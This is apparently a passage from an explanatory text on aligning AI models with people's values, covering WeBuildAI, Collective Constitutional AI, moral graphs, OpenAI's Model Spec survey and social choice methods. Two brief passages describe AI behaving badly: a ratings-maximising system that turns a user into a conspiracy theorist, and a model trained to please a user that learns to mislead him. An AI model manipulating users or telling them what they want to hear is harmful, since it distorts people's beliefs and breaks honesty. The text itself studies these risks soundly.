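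The argument against revising a model to match its user's latest judgement is that this judgement may come from hunger, tiredness or the pull of an immediate reward. People often plan to be patient and then give in. Blair and colleagues cite consumer research in which people who were prompted to think about trade-offs gave more stable answers. A considered judgement is therefore more likely to last.

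The model may also have influenced the user's latest judgement. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure +100. A system trained to maximise the total of Bob's ratings, each based on his preferences at the time, will convert him if it has at least three steps. The researchers compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each either rewarded unwelcome influence in some cases or was so restrictive that the system often could not act.

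Favouring considered judgements requires someone to decide which ones qualify, and a developer could dismiss any inconvenient instruction as hasty. Time spent thinking is a poor test of whether a judgement is considered. In the kidney study, people who took longer tended to be slightly less consistent, perhaps because they found the choices harder.

A workable compromise is for the model to follow the user's latest judgement for now, and for the developer to change the model permanently only once the user has considered that judgement. If the teacher tells the tutor on a Friday evening to just give everyone the answers, the tutor should do so for that session. The developer should retrain it only if she still wants this the following week, after seeing what the pupils learned. Alice's case is harder because she asked in advance to be refused. When she gave that instruction, her assistant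 could have asked how she wanted to cancel it, for example by repeating the refused request a day later.

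## Training one model on the input of many people

A teacher with her own AI tutor can decide alone how it should behave. If her whole department shares the tutor, three teachers may hold three considered views on whether it should show a stuck pupil the first line of a calculation, but it can have only one default. Someone has to choose how to combine their views, and that choice can decide the result. Fine-tuning on pooled comparisons combines views without anyone choosing how, and it gives more weight to teachers who supply more comparisons.

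### Models that vote for the people who built them

In an early alternative, people trained models of their own judgement and the models voted. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient spares volunteers a long drive but favours wealthier areas, where donors are often located.

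Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations built a total of 23 models. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation, given facts such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the weeks since the last delivery. The system estimated how much weight that person gave each fact. Many participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand. Fifteen of them compared their rule with the system's model, saw where each went wrong on new questions, and picked the one that would represent them.

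For the 14 participants with complete results, the learned models matched an average of 83% of their new answers and the handwritten rules 78%. Ten of the 15 participants chose the learned model. One man chose his handwritten rule, even though it matched 76% of his answers and the learned model 90%, because he thought a policy should follow from principles and distrusted his own case-by-case answers. A staff member found that the questions made her think about travel time while writing a rule made her think about poverty, so the way the researchers asked affected what people appeared to believe. She chose the learned model because she thought it was more practical.

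For every donation, each model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With *m* options, an option in position *k* on someone's list gets *m* − *k* points, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose three teachers rank four ways of helping a stuck pupil. Teachers A and B rank hints first and full answers last. Teacher C ranks hints last because they seem to her to frustrate pupils.

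| Way of helping | Teacher A | Teacher B | Teacher C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a hint | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Show the first line | 2 | 2 | 3 | **7** |
| Work through a similar problem | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Give the full answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Showing the first line gets the most points, although two of the three teachers would rather give a hint. That may be a sensible compromise, since every teacher ranks the first line first or second, or it may seem to overrule the majority. The result also depends on which options the developer offers. If the teachers had the same preferences but could choose only between the top two rows, the hint would have won by two points to one.

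In *WeBuildAI*, all but one participant thought that some groups should have more say than others. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. There were only three staff models, so each counted about as much as five recipient models or eight donor models. One volunteer, who cared most about poverty and access to food, noticed that staff gave these less weight. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it, but she trusted the charity less.

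The researchers simulated how the combined models would have allocated 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which is 0 when every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all, was 42, compared with 68 for the staff's own decisions. The typical recipient was in a poorer area than under the staff's decisions, and the median trip was slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. The simulation couldn't test whether volunteers would have signed up for the trips. The researchers built no models for the people who eat the food, because they thought these people knew too little about how deliveries worked and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

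A formula that ranks food pantries by weighing eight facts can't write a reply to a pupil. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes using the same kind of vote in AI systems assembled from models that different people contribute, but the researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally.

### Collective Constitutional AI, step by step

A general chatbot gets too many kinds of requests for people to rank the options each time. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead asked members of the public for standing rules. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into technology.

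1. The organisers recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
2. The organisers wrote 21 example statements about how an AI chatbot should behave, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements on Polis, an online discussion platform, and could then add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
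3. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that this kind of training couldn't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity. That left 275 statements.
4. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. The organisers kept the statements with the most support across both groups.
5. The organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
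6. They trained one model on these principles by the Constitutional AI procedure and another on Anthropic's published constitution, keeping everything else the same.

The score in the fourth step, called group-aware consensus, multiplies the groups' levels of agreement:

consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.74. If everyone in one group agrees and 72% of the other does, it scores 0.72, although the average of the two groups is still 86%. The cut-off was about 0.723, so only the evenly supported statement would pass. This scoring stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also excludes anything that matters to one group and not the other. The organisers set the cut-off by taking statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution, because they thought training was more likely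 to work with a list of similar length.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality, easily understood answers and adapting to people with disabilities. It also contained more descriptions of good behaviour and fewer prohibitions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
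| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The two models were equally capable and about equally helpful. Elo points summarise how often one model wins against another, and a model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the last score "harmlessness" in their text but "harmfulness" in their table, so it is unclear which model this small difference favours.

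The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a social bias test, including disability. The test asks questions about short passages that don't contain enough information to answer them, and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. The principles about disability may have helped. Those about impartiality may have helped too, if they made the model more likely to answer that the passage didn't contain enough information.

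A model can follow the public's principles and still give survey answers that are less like the public's. The public model's answers to opinion surveys were slightly less similar to those of every US political group than the answers from the model trained on Anthropic's constitution. The difference was two to three percentage points, probably because impartiality led the public model to decline to give an opinion more often. But it was more willing to answer contentious questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

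Hired raters from the labelling company Surge AI, not the 1,002 contributors, compared the models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to settle conflicts between principles. The experiment shows that ordinary people can supply a constitution without making a model less capable. Nobody asked the contributors whether the model did what they meant, so that is still unknown.

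### Asking which value is wiser

Statements that nearly everyone supports can be too vague to guide a model. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* gives the example of the public constitution's instruction to choose the response with the most good qualities. The paper, by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, proposes a "moral graph", a map of people's values with arrows from each value to ones that people consider wiser in a given situation.

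One trial had 500 participants, who resembled the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to handle a 10-year-old who won't do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

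A GPT-4 chatbot asked the participant what the reply should take into account. If she answered with a slogan, it asked about a choice she had made herself and what she had paid attention to at the time. It then wrote a "values card" listing those things, which she could edit. Someone who began with "pro-choice" might end up with a card about helping a person decide without pushing an agenda. Of all participants, 97% finished with a card.

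GPT-4 then wrote short stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what mattered in the old one or balanced it against something else. For the tutor, a story might describe a teacher who believed in letting pupils struggle and later learned to notice when they were no longer learning from it. If most participants agreed that she had become wiser, an arrow would link the two values in the graph.

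The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages. A value gets more credit for being judged wiser than another if that other value was itself judged wiser than several more. On the abortion question, a value from a woman who had faced the decision rose to the top of this ranking as more people took part, though it fell slightly in a simple count of votes. The researchers see this as a way for relevant experience to gain influence without anyone choosing the experts in advance, but one such case is weak evidence.

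Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if others had not judged their value the wisest. Three quarters said they had gained respect for other participants. However, the study of household energy agents showed that people can feel well represented by a model that often disagrees with them. The participants here were judging only the process and the graph, because the researchers left training a model on the graph to future work.

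GPT-4 may also have influenced the arrows, because it wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge this risk of bias. A developer could test for it by having the model write an equally persuasive story for the reverse change and checking whether people agree with that one too.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published on 27 August 2025, describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the US, reviewed model behaviour covered by OpenAI's existing rules, the Model Spec. They didn't read the Model Spec. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on matters where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four replies to each prompt, and explained their choices. They also rated grading criteria that OpenAI had written and added some of their own.

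GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. If this figure is for pairs of replies, random guessing would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI points out that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. Having the model also rank the replies without the Model Spec would have shown how much of the agreement came from the document.

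OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher caught some points the automated method missed, such as how participants wanted a model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to accept.

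LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update survey input from 1,000 global participants* summarises the main decisions:

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Make clear that models may write political content for a general audience, whatever the topic | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
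| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred |

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for declining the second proposal. Participants judged one reply at a time, and a persuasive message that seems harmless on its own can do damage when a campaign sends a million versions of it. But OpenAI didn't show participants its final wording, so they couldn't say whether it had understood them or respond to its reasons for declining.

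OpenAI has asked for public feedback more than once. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* mentions a pilot with more than 1,000 users alongside an earlier version of the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in collective alignment as a way to keep people in control of how AI behaves, but this doesn't bind the company to accept what people ask for.

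### Who decided what

| Project | Participants decided | Organisers decided |
|---|---|---|
| WeBuildAI | How much each fact counts, which model represents them, how many votes each group gets | Whom to include, which eight facts to offer, the Borda rule |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Most of the statements, all of the votes | Who counts as the public, the example statements, what to remove, the selection rule and cut-off, the final wording, how to train and test |
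| Moral graph | Their own values, which values are wiser | The three questions, what counts as a value and as wiser, GPT-4's instructions, how to rank the results |
| OpenAI's survey | Rankings, reasons and some criteria | The prompts and replies, how to interpret the Model Spec, which changes to propose and adopt |

Some of these decisions are hard to hand over to participants. A thousand people can't easily merge their own duplicate statements, and somebody has to write the first question. Participants could make other decisions with little extra effort. The food charity's stakeholders set their own voting weights, and Huang and colleagues could have shown contributors the reworded principles before training.

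### When agreement is only verbal

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reanalysed what PRISM's participants had written about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted plain facts, some wanted all sides of an argument so they could decide for themselves, and others wanted sources that experts accept. A few wanted answers that were unpopular or politically incorrect. Nearly all of them might vote for "The AI should be truthful", which would then score well on group-aware consensus. But they would disagree about how the model should answer a question on which most experts hold one view and many members of the public hold another.

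People disagreed openly on other matters. Of the 15% who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. One person thought even "a false compassion would go a long way", while another called humanlike AI "very creepy". Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, some because they saw them as censorship. Many answers also included conditions that a choice between two replies can't record, such as never sounding human unless the user asks.

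These percentages show what people thought to mention, not everything they wanted. Answers averaged 40 words, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Sorting the answers into values also took judgement, and two people who did it independently agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49). The finding that one word covers several meanings is better supported than the counts, because it rests directly on what people wrote.

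It is compatible with the small gain from personalised fine-tuning in PRISM-X, because people there judged whole replies in ordinary conversations. Two people can like the same reply about a family quarrel and still disagree about what a model should say on vaccines.

### Shared defaults, personal models and formal votes

The best argument for a shared default is that some behaviour affects people other than the user. A user can't reasonably opt out of a rule against helping someone target voters, because the voters are the ones who would be harmed. A single set of rules is also easier for outsiders to inspect than a million personal ones, and it protects the many users who never open a settings page. There is some agreement to build on, since most statements in the Collective Constitutional AI vote had a clear majority for or against them.

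Personal models make more sense where one user's choice doesn't harm anyone else. They can suit both the person who wants false compassion and the person who finds it creepy, whereas a shared default would suit only one of them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore suggest that developers consider personalising models to different sets of values. But truthfulness is a poor candidate for personalisation, even if people define it differently. In one PRISM conversation the pair examined, a user dismissed accurate replies about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda, so a model trained to please him would learn to mislead him.

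Some questions need one answer even though people disagree about them. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should settle these questions with methods from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences. These methods let researchers prove what a voting rule will and won't do before anyone uses it. They criticise Collective Constitutional AI for offering no such guarantees, and point out that choosing a constitution resembles electing a committee, with principles as the candidates.

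Suppose ten teachers have to choose ten principles for a shared tutor. Seven support ten principles based on hints, the other three support ten based on worked examples, and neither group supports any of the other's principles.

| Selection rule | Principles chosen |
|---|---|
| Most votes | Ten based on hints |
| Proportional representation | Seven based on hints, three based on worked examples |
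| Group-aware consensus | No basis for choosing, since every principle scores zero |

Proportional representation looks fairest, but it would give the tutor contradictory principles, and the model would have to choose which to follow. A fair vote on principles doesn't guarantee fair treatment in each conversation. The teachers might do better to vote first on how the tutor should handle particular cases, such as a pupil who has failed twice, and then write the principles.

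Bachmann and colleagues would also test the finished system against properties that a good voting rule should have. For example, if everyone prefers one reply to another, the system shouldn't give the one they like less. Nobody should get a worse result by taking part than by staying away. They note that treating everyone equally isn't enough, because a developer who ignores everybody also treats them equally. Their paper is theoretical and reports no tests on real systems. They also accept that people may need time to discuss technical questions before a vote means much.

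The department could try the participation test on a small scale. The developer would train one tutor on all the teachers' input and another on everyone's except Teacher C's, and Teacher C would compare their replies blind. If she prefers the tutor trained without her input, something went wrong in the steps from her vote to the trained model. If she can't tell them apart, her input may have made no difference, or her colleagues may already have asked for what she wanted.
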